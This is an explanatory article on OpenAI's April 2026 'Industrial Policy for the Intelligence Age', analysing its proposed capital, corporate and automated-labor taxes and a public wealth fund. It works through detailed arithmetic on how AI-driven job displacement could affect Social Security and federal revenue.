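# The tax and wealth-sharing proposals in OpenAI's April 2026 policy blueprint

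## What OpenAI published in April 2026

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page policy paper. In it, OpenAI suggests how the US government could tax the wealth that artificial intelligence creates, share some of it with every citizen, and support people whose work machines take over. Journalists and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, call the paper a blueprint, but it is less finished than that word suggests.

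OpenAI issued the blueprint as a company. Its global affairs team wrote it, according to Goldman (2026) in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. People call it "Altman's blueprint" because Altman presented it in an interview with the news outlet Axios. That name can mislead, because the blueprint doesn't include a tax formula Altman has proposed elsewhere. As Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Altman proposed paying for a national fund with a yearly tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value, payable in shares.

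OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the short announcement that came with the paper, calls the ideas "ambitious, but intentionally early and exploratory" and offers them as a starting point for others to refine, challenge or choose among. The company asked for comments by email, offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and promised discussions at a workshop due to open in Washington that May. Critics doubted the company's motive. Salvaggio (2026), for example, reads the document as marketing copy in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*.

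Altman was just as cautious in the interview, which Axios released as the video *OpenAI’s warning*. When the interviewer, Mike Allen, called the paper an agenda, Altman replied that the word was too strong and that some of the ideas would be good and some bad. Asked which proposal was most doable, he chose building more energy supply, faster, to keep electricity prices down. He said big changes to the tax system were inside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can treat as respectable, "but near the edges". He also said that a senior Republican, whom he would not name, had told him that capitalism depends on some balance between labor and capital and that AI may give capital far too much leverage. Altman took this as a sign that society is ready for the conversation, though one anecdote is weak evidence for that. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* was more skeptical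 and judged many of the proposals to be outside what was politically plausible at the time.

### The reasoning

OpenAI starts with the length of tasks AI can handle. The best systems have gone from tasks that take a person minutes to ones that take hours, and OpenAI expects them to reach projects that take months, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Superintelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans use AI, would come later.

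If machines do more of the work, less of the country's income may go to workers as wages and more to business owners as profit.

One partner in a hypothetical couple earns $80,000 a year handling insurance claims. That salary is **labor income**, what people earn by working. It is subject to **payroll tax**, a tax on wages that funds Social Security (the federal pension and disability program) and part of Medicare, the health program mainly for people over 65. Employer and employee each pay 7.65%, so the government collects $12,240 a year in payroll tax from this job. The couple also received $600 in dividends from shares they own. Dividends are **capital income**, what people and companies earn by owning things, as are profits and interest. The shares cost $20,000 and are now worth $30,000. The $10,000 rise is a **capital gain**, another form of capital income. The US normally taxes such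 a gain only when the owner sells, which Equitable Growth's *Taxing Capital* (2016) describes as a weakness.

If the insurer hands the claims work to software, the salary ends, and so does the $12,240 in payroll tax. The savings become profit, shared by the insurer and the software's maker. That profit is subject to the 21% corporate income tax but not to payroll tax. Tax rates on individuals also favor capital. Axios puts the top federal rate at 37% on labor income and 20% on capital gains.

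OpenAI is concerned about the same shift across the whole economy. It warns that this "could erode the tax base" that funds Social Security, Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes), SNAP (food assistance) and housing aid. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

Besides lost tax revenue, OpenAI sees a risk that the gains from AI will gather in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", even as more and more people use the technology. A government could tax profits heavily enough to keep Social Security solvent without changing who owns the AI companies, which helps explain why OpenAI proposes an investment fund for citizens as well as taxes.

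Finally, OpenAI calls for government action. It grants that in normal times the case for leaving markets alone is strong, but argues that new technologies can create risks that existing institutions cannot manage. It cites the Progressive Era and the New Deal as precedents. In the Progressive Era, roughly the 1890s to the 1910s, American reformers responded to industrialization by acting against monopolies, passing food and workplace safety laws and, in 1913, securing a constitutional amendment that opened the way for the modern federal income tax. In the New Deal of the 1930s, Franklin Roosevelt's government created Social Security and unemployment insurance, protected the right to bargain collectively, and set a national minimum wage and limits on working hours. The payroll tax that OpenAI now worries about also dates from the New Deal. OpenAI argues that superintelligence will require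 "an even more ambitious form of industrial policy".

The comparison with earlier reforms is too generous to the blueprint. Nemitz (2026) points out in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* that those reforms put binding legal obligations on companies, whereas OpenAI's proposals are largely non-binding.

The early part of the reasoning is also better supported than the middle. Anyone can check that AI systems now handle longer tasks than they used to. Whether employers will respond by cutting staff or by giving the same staff more work is a forecast, and OpenAI says only that the composition of economic activity "may shift". Altman conceded in the interview that society might take much longer to change than OpenAI expects, even if the technology develops as expected.

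### The economic measures

OpenAI's global affairs team summarizes the paper in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, giving each idea one line. The economic ideas are below, with the larger ones split into their parts.

| Measure | What it would do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on capital gains "at the top" | Take more of what the richest people make when they sell assets | Tax |
| Higher taxes on corporate income | Take a larger share of company profits | Tax |
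| "Targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" | Tax profits that firms keep earning from AI | Tax |
| Automated-labor tax | Tax the use of machines or software for work people did | Tax |
| Retention credit ("wage-linked incentives") | Cut taxes for firms that keep, retrain or invest in workers | Tax reduction; depends on employers |
| Public Wealth Fund | Invest in AI companies and other firms for all citizens, and possibly pay them the returns | Transfer |
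| Adaptive safety nets | Raise unemployment benefits, cash aid and other support automatically when job losses from AI cross a set level, then lower them again | Transfer |
| Family benefit | Support people who care for others, alongside part-time work or study | Transfer |
| Pathways into care work | Help displaced workers into childcare, elder care, education and health jobs | Public program |
| Portable benefits | Let health cover, retirement savings and training follow workers from job to job | Change to the benefits system |
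| Efficiency dividends | Pass firms' AI savings to workers, for example as larger retirement contributions | Depends on employers |
| Four-day-week pilots | Test a 32-hour week at full pay, and keep it if output holds up | Depends on employers and unions |
| Worker voice | Give employees a formal say in how their firm uses AI | Depends on employers |
| Help for "AI-first entrepreneurs" | Offer small grants, model contracts and shared services to people starting businesses | Transfer, in part |
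| "Right to AI" | Make basic AI access free or cheap | Public service |
| Grid expansion | Build power lines and energy supply through public-private partnerships | Public and private investment |
| Laboratory network | Spread AI-equipped labs across universities, community colleges and hospitals | Research investment |

The automated-labor tax got most of the headlines. Allen and VandeHei (2026), in *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, list it under "robot taxes", while OpenAI calls it "taxes related to automated labor". In a passage that Angelo (2026) quotes in full in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, OpenAI writes that policymakers "could" rely more on taxing capital. The automated-labor tax is the most tentative suggestion in that sentence, given only as an example of the "new approaches" policymakers might explore.

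OpenAI also says governments should pair any increase in taxes on capital with the retention credit, which it likens to the existing tax credits for research and development, as CFO Dive reports. It says the whole package is meant to stabilize funding for "essential programs" and help workers through the transition. That does not explain where the money for the new transfers would come from. A larger safety net costs the most when many people are out of work, and the Public Wealth Fund needs money to invest before it can pay anyone.

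The efficiency dividend and the shorter working week have a different limit. Both reach people through their employer rather than the government, so neither helps a claims handler who has lost their job. The transfers, and any help finding other work, matter far more to someone in that position.

OpenAI gives no tax rates and doesn't say how the taxes would be collected, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. It also doesn't say how large the fund would be, and it leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. It gives no timetable. The four-day-week proposal is more specific than most, setting the week at 32 hours and requiring output and service to stay level. For almost all the other measures, estimates of what they would raise or pay have to rely on assumptions OpenAI did not supply or on the record of similar taxes and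 funds.

The other half of the blueprint, "Building a Resilient Society", deals with safety. It proposes audits of the most powerful models, incident reporting, international cooperation and plans for containing dangerous systems.

### The change since January 2025

Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had published a very different paper with a similar name, *AI in America: OpenAI's Economic Blueprint*. In it, OpenAI mostly asked for government help with building AI infrastructure. The company wanted special zones with faster permits for power plants and other AI infrastructure, federal purchase commitments and credit support for large projects, and national rules instead of differing state ones. It warned that an estimated $175 billion in global funds waiting to be invested would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States failed to attract it.

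Ordinary people were to benefit through "the new jobs and growth" that construction would bring. OpenAI proposed no new taxes, no citizens' fund and no payments to displaced workers. It came closest to making AI companies share anything when it suggested that the government require them to provide computing power to public universities.

OpenAI's tone had begun to change by October 2025, when it wrote in a paper on the workforce that "some jobs will disappear" (OpenAI, 2025). It had previously asked the federal government to act as a customer and guarantor. By April 2026 it was also inviting the government to tax the industry and invest in it on the public's behalf. OpenAI still wants faster grid expansion backed by public money, but it now stipulates that data centers "pay their own way on energy" so that households do not subsidize them.

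## How AI could drain the taxes that pay for social programs

OpenAI groups Social Security with Medicaid, SNAP and housing assistance in its warning, but Social Security has its own tax, which falls only on earnings. The other three draw on the general budget, where taxes on profits can make up for lost taxes on wages. A shift from labor income to capital income would therefore hurt Social Security far more than the other programs, and under some conditions it would leave the general budget with more money.

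### Where each program gets its money

Employers and employees each pay a 7.65% payroll tax. Social Security receives 6.2 percentage points of that, on wages up to a cap of $184,500 in 2026. Those payments brought in $1.32 trillion in 2025, or 91% of the program's income, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Board of Trustees* (2026). Interest on the program's reserves added $69 billion, and income tax that retirees pay on their benefits added $58 billion. The money goes into two trust funds, one for retirees and survivors and one for disabled workers. By law, Social Security can pay benefits only from those funds and cannot borrow.

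The other 1.45% goes to Medicare's hospital insurance, which works in much the same way but has no cap on the wages taxed. OpenAI leaves Medicare off its list but includes Medicaid and SNAP, which, unlike Medicare's hospital insurance, don't depend on payroll tax.

Medicaid has no dedicated federal tax. The states run it, and the federal government covers at least half the cost of care from general revenue, a pool that includes income tax, corporate tax and borrowed money. The federal share was about $717 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026). General revenue also pays for SNAP benefits and housing aid.

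No payroll tax funds Medicaid or SNAP, so Fortune (2026) was only half right when it retold OpenAI's warning as one about wage and payroll taxes that fund all of these programs. Wages still matter to both programs because individual income tax, most of which comes from wages, is the largest part of general revenue. But no rule ties what the programs spend to what the Treasury collects that year. Both kept paying in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, even though the federal government spent $1.99 trillion more than it took in, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Falling revenue would hurt them only if Congress responded by cutting them. That danger is real, since Congress cut both in 2025 in a law that also lowered taxes. Social Security benefits, by contrast, fall without a vote when the program's reserves run out.

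State budgets are more fragile than the federal budget because nearly all states have to balance theirs. States pay the share of Medicaid's costs that the federal government doesn't cover, and from October 2027 many will also have to pay up to 15% of SNAP benefits. A state that relies on income tax from well-paid office workers could have to cut Medicaid in the same year that those workers lose their jobs.

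### What the government collects now

Federal receipts reached a record $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026. The newest breakdown by tax, in the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026), covers the first ten months of that year. The shares for fiscal 2025 come from the Joint Economic Committee.

| Source of federal revenue | Fiscal 2025 | October 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 50.7% | 52.8% |
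| Payroll tax and other social insurance | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Customs duties | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Everything else | 3.5% | 3.3% |

The taxes in the top two rows make up 87% of revenue. Most of that comes from wages, though individual income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and the profits of many small businesses. Corporate income tax, one of the taxes OpenAI wants the government to rely on, raises a thirteenth as much as those two combined.

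Corporate tax receipts also fell by 24% in those ten months compared with a year earlier, which the American Action Forum (2026) attributes to the 2025 tax act, including its larger deductions for business investment. Payroll tax receipts rose by 3% and individual income tax receipts by 7%, as wages and salaries grew. So far, the wage tax base that OpenAI worries about has grown, while Congress has reduced the corporate tax base that is supposed to replace it.

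Social Security is short of money even without AI. It has spent more than its total income every year since 2021, and the 2025 gap of $160 billion left it with $2.56 trillion in reserves. The trustees expect the retirement fund to run out in the last quarter of 2032, when incoming money would cover 78% of benefits. If Congress let the retirement and disability funds share their reserves, the combined reserves would last until 2034, when income would cover 83% of benefits.

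AI has little to do with Social Security's projected shortfall. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) puts the shortfall at 4.42% of taxable payroll over 75 years, up from 3.82% in the previous year's report, and attributes more than half of the increase to lower birth rates. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) raises the forecast for growth in average real earnings by 0.28 percentage points a year through 2035. Any wages lost to AI would make the shortfall larger than officially projected.

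### One job, replaced by software

Suppose a single worker without children earns $100,000 in 2026, and the employer hands the job to software.

While the job exists, its $100,000 salary yields $15,300 a year in payroll tax, counting both the employer's and the worker's halves. Of that, $12,400 goes to Social Security and $2,900 to Medicare. The worker also owes income tax on what remains after the standard deduction. The 2025 tax act set that deduction at $15,750 for single filers and tied it to inflation, as the White House (2026) explains, which makes it $16,100 for 2026 and leaves $83,900 of taxable income. The worker pays 10% on the first $12,400, 12% on the next $38,000 and 22% on the remaining $33,500, for a total of $13,170. Together, the two taxes come to $28,470.

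The employer saves $107,650, which is the salary plus its half of the payroll tax. If it pays $40,000 a year for the software and the supplier has almost no costs, the employer's profit rises by $67,650 and the supplier's by $40,000. Both pay the 21% corporate rate, so the Treasury collects $22,607. That is $5,863 less than the job used to bring in, a loss of about a fifth.

The loss falls entirely on the trust funds. Social Security loses $12,400 and Medicare loses $2,900, and nothing replaces either amount because corporate tax goes into general revenue. General revenue loses $13,170 in income tax but gains $22,607 in corporate tax, a net gain of $9,437. For this job, OpenAI's warning holds for Social Security, but the general revenue that helps fund Medicaid and SNAP rises instead of falling.

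That result depends on both companies paying the full rate, and they may not. An AI supplier that spends more than it earns owes no corporate tax and can carry the loss forward to reduce later tax bills. The buyer may also owe less in the first year if, instead of paying a yearly fee, it spends $200,000 on equipment and software that last five years. Spreading the deduction over those years would give it $40,000 a year, the same as the fee, but the 2025 act lets it deduct the whole $200,000 at once. The first-year deduction is then $92,350 larger than the savings on labor, and the buyer uses the excess to cut the tax on its other profits.

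| Change in federal revenue | Both companies pay full tax | Supplier owes no tax | Supplier owes no tax and buyer deducts everything at once (first year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and income tax | −$28,470 | −$28,470 | −$28,470 |
| Corporate tax | +$22,607 | +$14,207 | −$19,394 |
| **Total** | **−$5,863** | **−$14,263** | **−$47,864** |
| General revenue only | +$9,437 | +$1,037 | −$32,564 |

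The last column overstates the long-run loss of tax revenue. In each of the next four years the buyer has nothing left to deduct and pays $22,607, so the five-year total matches the middle column. For a single purchase, the immediate deduction only delays the tax. But when companies across the economy buy more equipment every year, they claim new deductions before they have paid all the tax that earlier ones delayed, so the Treasury can wait a long time for the money. The middle column also somewhat overstates the loss, because a supplier that loses money still pays engineers, landlords and power companies, who owe taxes of their own. The money it spends on imported chips mostly escapes US tax.

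The Treasury's loss depends heavily on the worker's pay. In the same calculation, with both companies paying in full, the Treasury loses only $167 on a $50,000 job but about $20,400 on a $200,000 job. Income tax rates rise with pay while the corporate rate is flat, so the government loses much more per dollar of wages when software replaces lawyers than when it replaces clerks.

These figures leave out state taxes, unemployment benefits, the tax that shareholders pay on their dividends and capital gains, and the worker's next job. If the worker soon finds another job at the same salary, the government gets its $28,470 back and also keeps the corporate tax. The drain that OpenAI describes happens only if people stay out of work or accept lower pay.

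### A test case: a tenth of all wages

The same arithmetic works for the whole country. Suppose that 10% of US wages, about $1.2 trillion a year, becomes company profit instead. This test case is an illustration, not a forecast, and it gives a fixed amount of lost revenue to compare with the size of each proposal.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the lost wages come evenly from every pay level, that total output and prices stay the same, and that displaced workers find no other work. Income tax would have taken 15% of the lost wages, a little more than the 13% on the $100,000 job, because high earners pay higher rates. As before, it leaves out state taxes, taxes on shareholders, and spending on benefits.

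Social Security then loses $132 billion a year, a tenth of its payroll tax. Medicare loses its 2.9% tax on $1.2 trillion in wages, or $35 billion. Together, those payroll tax losses come to $167 billion, and income tax falls by another $180 billion. Company profits rise by the $1.2 trillion plus $83 billion, the companies' half of the lost payroll tax. If all of that profit were taxed at 21%, corporate tax would rise by $270 billion.

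| Yearly change, in billions | All new profit bears the 21% tax | Half does | None does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax | −$167 | −$167 | −$167 |
| Individual income tax | −$180 | −$180 | −$180 |
| Corporate income tax | +$270 | +$135 | $0 |
| **Total** | **−$77** | **−$212** | **−$347** |
| As a share of fiscal 2026 revenue | −1.4% | −3.9% | −6.4% |
| General revenue only | +$90 | −$45 | −$180 |

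The middle column is probably closer to what current law would produce, because investment deductions reduced corporate receipts so much in 2026. General revenue breaks even when about two-thirds of the new profit is fully taxed. If the share is lower, OpenAI's warning also applies to Medicaid and SNAP.

Social Security loses the same $132 billion in every column. Its 2025 gap of $160 billion would have been about $290 billion. When the combined reserves ran out, incoming money would cover roughly 75% of benefits instead of 83%. (Benefits depend on what people earned over their careers, so lower wages would eventually shrink what the program owes, but that takes decades.)

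In the case shown in the left-hand column, at least, Congress could cover this shortfall without raising taxes by moving some of the extra corporate tax into the trust funds. It did something similar in 2011 and 2012, when it cut workers' payroll tax by two percentage points and repaid Social Security out of general revenue. Part of the problem OpenAI raises is therefore which account receives the money. The rest is a loss of total revenue, and making it up would take new taxes, such as the higher taxes on capital that OpenAI suggests, or more borrowing.

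The test case's biggest omission is economic growth. Companies buy software to produce more as well as to save on wages. If AI made the economy 1.4% larger and the government taxed the extra output at today's average rate, the added revenue would cover the $77 billion loss. Closing the $212 billion gap would take growth of almost 4%.

### If labor's share keeps falling

The test case moves a little under 4% of national output, which is roughly $31 trillion, from workers to owners. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers how a government could raise money if the shift went much further because machines could do essentially all economically valuable work.

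Korinek and Lockwood use a standard model in which output is Y = AK^αL^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology and α is a number between 0 and 1. When companies compete for workers and pay them what an extra hour of work adds to output, wages make up a share 1 − α of output and the owners of capital get the rest. A tax on wages at rate τ then raises a share τ(1 − α) of output. A 25% tax raises 15% of output when labor's share is 60%, but only 5% when labor's share is 20%. Raising 15% would then take a 75% tax, at which many people would stop working. As α approaches 1, the most any wage tax can raise approaches zero. Korinek and Lockwood add that revenue would fall short just as displaced workers needed more help.

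The paper treats this outcome as uncertain, since people may keep paying for human-made goods and services even when machines could provide them. It focuses on heavy displacement partly because existing tax advice would need the most rethinking in that case.

Their theory also gives a reason to favor the immediate deduction. It separates the normal return on capital, which is the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, from economic rent, which is any profit beyond that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing rent doesn't, because the investor would have gone ahead anyway. A company that deducts an investment immediately gets 21% of the cost back from the government, which later takes 21% of the proceeds. If the company can't also deduct interest, it pays no net tax on an investment that earns only the normal return, so the tax falls only on rent.

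So the deduction that empties the right-hand column of the $100,000 example has a respectable purpose, but it makes revenue depend on how much rent there is. If one or two AI companies dominate, rents could be large. If dozens of suppliers compete and prices fall toward cost, the savings from replacing workers go to customers through cheaper insurance or software, and neither a wage tax nor a profit tax raises much revenue from them. Governments could still tax consumption. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favor consumption taxes as the main source of revenue once labor's role has shrunk, supported by taxes on ordinary capital income. OpenAI's blueprint instead emphasizes taxing capital.

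### What has happened to jobs and pay so far

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed employment from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to the summer of 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The study compared workers within the same firm, so companies shrinking across the board would not explain the result. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay barely changed.

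That finding is serious for entry-level hiring but matters less for tax revenue, because people in their early twenties earn a small share of the country's wages and some of those who missed out on jobs exposed to AI will have found other work.

Broader studies from the same period found almost no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either measure. In the US, the Budget Lab at Yale tracked how quickly the mix of occupations was changing and found no clear change in pace after ChatGPT's release. Both studies average over workers of all ages, which could hide a drop among the youngest. They are also weak evidence about AI agents that can do a whole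 day's work, because they mostly cover a time when people used chatbots for help with parts of a job.

More recent reviews still find modest effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper that mostly reflects evidence up to June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call the effects on the labor market "small and somewhat mixed" and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, took a similar view in July. As Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Furman saw signs of disruption among young workers and in particular industries, but not across the wider economy, and guessed that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to get large gains from AI. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, dismissed the layoffs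 that technology companies blame on AI as a correction for overhiring during the pandemic.

The wider job market makes it hard to tell who is right. InvestmentNews reported in April 2026 that white-collar payrolls had shrunk for 29 months in a row, which economists described as unprecedented outside a recession. But hiring was weak nearly everywhere. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (February 2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr pointed out that job creation had been close to zero over the previous year and that the labor force had hardly grown. With few new workers looking for jobs, unemployment can stay level even when employers hire very little.

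AI spending is also supporting employment, which may hide some of the job losses. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would look without the boom. Building data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by November 2026, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more, the boom raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The simulation covers only spending, so it leaves out workers replaced by software and any gain in productivity. The results still suggest that the boom was supporting wages, and the taxes on them, in 2026. Furman warns that if the share gains vanished, much of that growth could go too. Tax receipts would then fall even if AI replaced no more workers.

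Economists also disagree about productivity, which determines how much growth might offset the losses in the test case. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported the argument that the economic benefits from AI had arrived, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. In July, Furman estimated that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019. At today's average tax rate, the revenue from that gain would cover about a third of the smallest loss in the test case.

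Labor's share of income has fallen, but most of the fall came before ChatGPT. In businesses outside farming, it went from about 63% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, dominant companies and earlier kinds of automation. Payroll tax receipts kept growing through most of those years because the economy grew faster than labor's share shrank. The test case would add a drop roughly half as large. Economic growth could well make up for that drop if it were spread over another 25 years, but if it came within five, Social Security would lose the money just as its reserves were running out.

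## Higher taxes on profits and capital gains

If wages bring in less tax, the government can tax the owners of capital more. OpenAI suggests three ways to do this in the sentence Angelo quotes: "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", higher taxes on "corporate income", or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". The blueprint doesn't give a corporate tax rate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, calls this a diplomatic omission and suspects that OpenAI knows where the political dangers are.

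The choice between taxing profits and taxing capital gains matters because AI has so far created far more wealth in share prices than in profits. Investors valued Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*. About $108 billion of the increase was new cash. The other roughly $800 billion was growth in the company's value, and shareholders who have kept their shares owe no tax on it.

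### Capital gains at the top

The 20% top rate on capital gains applies to shares held for more than a year. A separate 3.8% tax on investment income raises the total to 23.8%, compared with 37% on wages. For a single person, the 20% rate starts at about $545,000 of taxable income in 2026. OpenAI doesn't say whether "at the top" means everyone above that income or a much smaller group. If Congress taxed these gains like wages and kept the extra 3.8%, the top rate would be 40.8%.

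Supporters of the lower rate point out that the company has already paid tax on the profits behind the gain. After 21% corporate tax and 23.8% tax on the gain, an owner keeps about 60 cents of each dollar of profit, close to what a top earner keeps from a dollar of wages. The argument is weaker when the company has paid no corporate tax, although the price investors paid should already reflect its future tax bills.

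When the tax is due can matter more than the rate. If an investor buys $1 million of shares that pay no dividends and rise by 10% a year, the shares will be worth $17.4 million after 30 years.

| When the tax falls due | Rate | What the owner or heirs keep |
|---|---|---|
| Every year, on that year's growth | 23.8% | $9.1 million |
| On sale after 30 years | 40.8% | $10.7 million |
| On sale after 30 years | 23.8% | $13.5 million |
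| Never, because the owner dies and the heirs sell | 0% | $17.4 million |

An investor who pays 40.8% tax on gains at the end of an investment does better than one who pays 23.8% on gains every year, because the deferred tax stays invested and keeps earning returns. The advantage is greatest for shares that grow fast and pay no dividends, and shares in AI companies tend to fit this description.

Heirs can avoid the tax through a rule called stepped-up basis. When an owner dies, the law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at that day's price, so nobody pays income tax on the shares' growth during the owner's lifetime. A founder whose shares cost almost nothing and are now worth $1 billion would owe about $238 million if they sold them. The founder could instead borrow $50 million against the shares to live on, since a loan isn't income. After the founder's death, the heirs could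 sell enough shares to repay the loan and owe no income tax on the gain. Estate tax takes 40% of what a person leaves above $15 million, but families can reduce it with trusts and gifts, and it would apply even if the founder had sold the shares and paid tax on the gain.

A higher capital gains rate encourages owners to put off selling. In 2021 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that raising the top rate from 20% to 39.6% would reduce revenue by $33 billion over ten years for this reason. If Congress also ended stepped-up basis, the same increase would raise $113 billion. OpenAI's phrase "higher taxes" could cover both changes, but a higher rate alone might not raise any revenue.

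Congress could also tax gains every year, before any sale. This is easiest for shares that trade on an exchange, though some owners would have to sell shares to pay the tax. Shares in a private company are harder to tax because the last price investors paid may be out of date and the owner may have no buyer. Letting owners pay in shares would avoid the need for cash. The tax would also be politically difficult. Lichtenberg recalls that President Biden's plan to tax unsold gains pushed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to back Donald Trump in 2024.

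Even a yearly tax on individuals would miss a large part of the gain, because charities and pension funds pay no capital gains tax and foreign investors generally owe no US tax on gains from shares. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held about a quarter of the company after a 2025 restructuring. GIC, Singapore's state investment fund, was one of the two lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

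### Corporate income

Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017. A company that makes a loss owes no corporate tax, and it can carry the loss forward indefinitely to offset up to 80% of its profit in a later year. Since 2023 a 15% minimum tax has applied to companies that report average profits of more than $1 billion a year to their investors, but a company with losses doesn't owe this tax either.

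Anthropic would therefore pay little or nothing at the moment. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it had made an operating profit of $974 million. A 21% tax on that profit alone would bring in $205 million, but companies pay tax on the whole year's result. Anthropic's operating loss over the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, so on those figures it would owe nothing at either 21% or 28%.

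Operating profit is only a rough guide to taxable profit. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that holders can convert into shares. Companies generally can't deduct such a charge, but they can deduct the value of shares they give employees, measured when the employees receive them. After a steep rise in the share price, that deduction can offset years of profit. The employees owe income tax and payroll tax on the same amount, so the government then collects tax from them instead of from the company.

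OpenAI is further from paying tax on its profits. It had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. If the whole loss counted as a tax loss, it could save OpenAI $2.6 billion in future tax at today's rate and $3.4 billion at 28%. OpenAI would eventually pay more under the higher rate if it became very profitable, but until then other companies would pay the increase it recommends.

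Anthropic spent $9.9 billion of its $17.5 billion in third-quarter operating expenses on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra. That money becomes revenue for cloud companies and chipmakers. For now, a higher corporate rate would tax AI mainly through these suppliers' profits.

In the test case, $1.2 trillion of wages becomes profit. Raising the corporate tax rate from 21% to 28% would bring in an extra 7% of that, or $84 billion a year. Employers also no longer pay payroll tax on those wages, and counting that saving as profit raises the figure to $90 billion.

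| Yearly change in federal revenue, in billions | All new profit bears the tax | Half does | None does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate rate of 21% | −$77 | −$212 | −$347 |
| Corporate rate of 28% | +$13 | −$167 | −$347 |

The higher rate would also apply to the profits companies already make. Based on fiscal 2026 receipts, that would add roughly $115 billion a year if companies changed nothing in response, and would reduce the loss in the middle column to about $50 billion.

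Closing gaps in the tax base could raise more revenue than increasing the rate. If half of the new profit escapes tax, raising the rate to 28% would recover $45 billion from the other half, while taxing all of it at the current 21% would recover $135 billion. Replacing the lost wage taxes from the new profit alone would require a rate of 27% if all of that profit were taxable, but 54% if only half were.

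Congress could start by ending the interest deduction on debt-financed investments that companies write off immediately. If it kept the write-off, the tax would fall only on economic rent. Korinek and Lockwood note that a company can face a negative tax rate on an investment if it writes off the cost early and also deducts the interest on the loan. Say a company borrows $100 at 5% to buy equipment that brings in exactly $105 a year later, so it breaks even before tax. Deducting the $100 at once saves it $21 in tax. A year later it deducts $5 of interest from its $105 and pays the $21 back. The government has effectively lent it $21 for a year without interest, which is worth about $1. On a $10 billion data center built with borrowed money, the same arrangement would be worth about $100 million.

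### "Sustained AI-driven returns"

The US has no general tax on unusually high profits, but it had one during both world wars and the Korean War. During the Second World War, companies could subtract either most of their average prewar profit or a fixed return on their capital, and paid up to 95% tax on the rest.

OpenAI never uses the word "rent" in the blueprint. A tax on rent is still the most natural reading of "sustained" returns, which would be profits that stay high after competitors have had time to catch up. The basic formula is:

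**tax = rate × (profit − normal return × capital invested)**

An AI company with $50 billion invested might earn $20 billion a year. If investors need a 10% return to make the investment worthwhile, $5 billion of that is the normal return and the other $15 billion is rent. A 30% tax on the rent would raise $4.5 billion, on top of ordinary corporate tax. A data center operator that earns $10 billion on $100 billion of capital would pay no rent tax, because it makes only the normal return.

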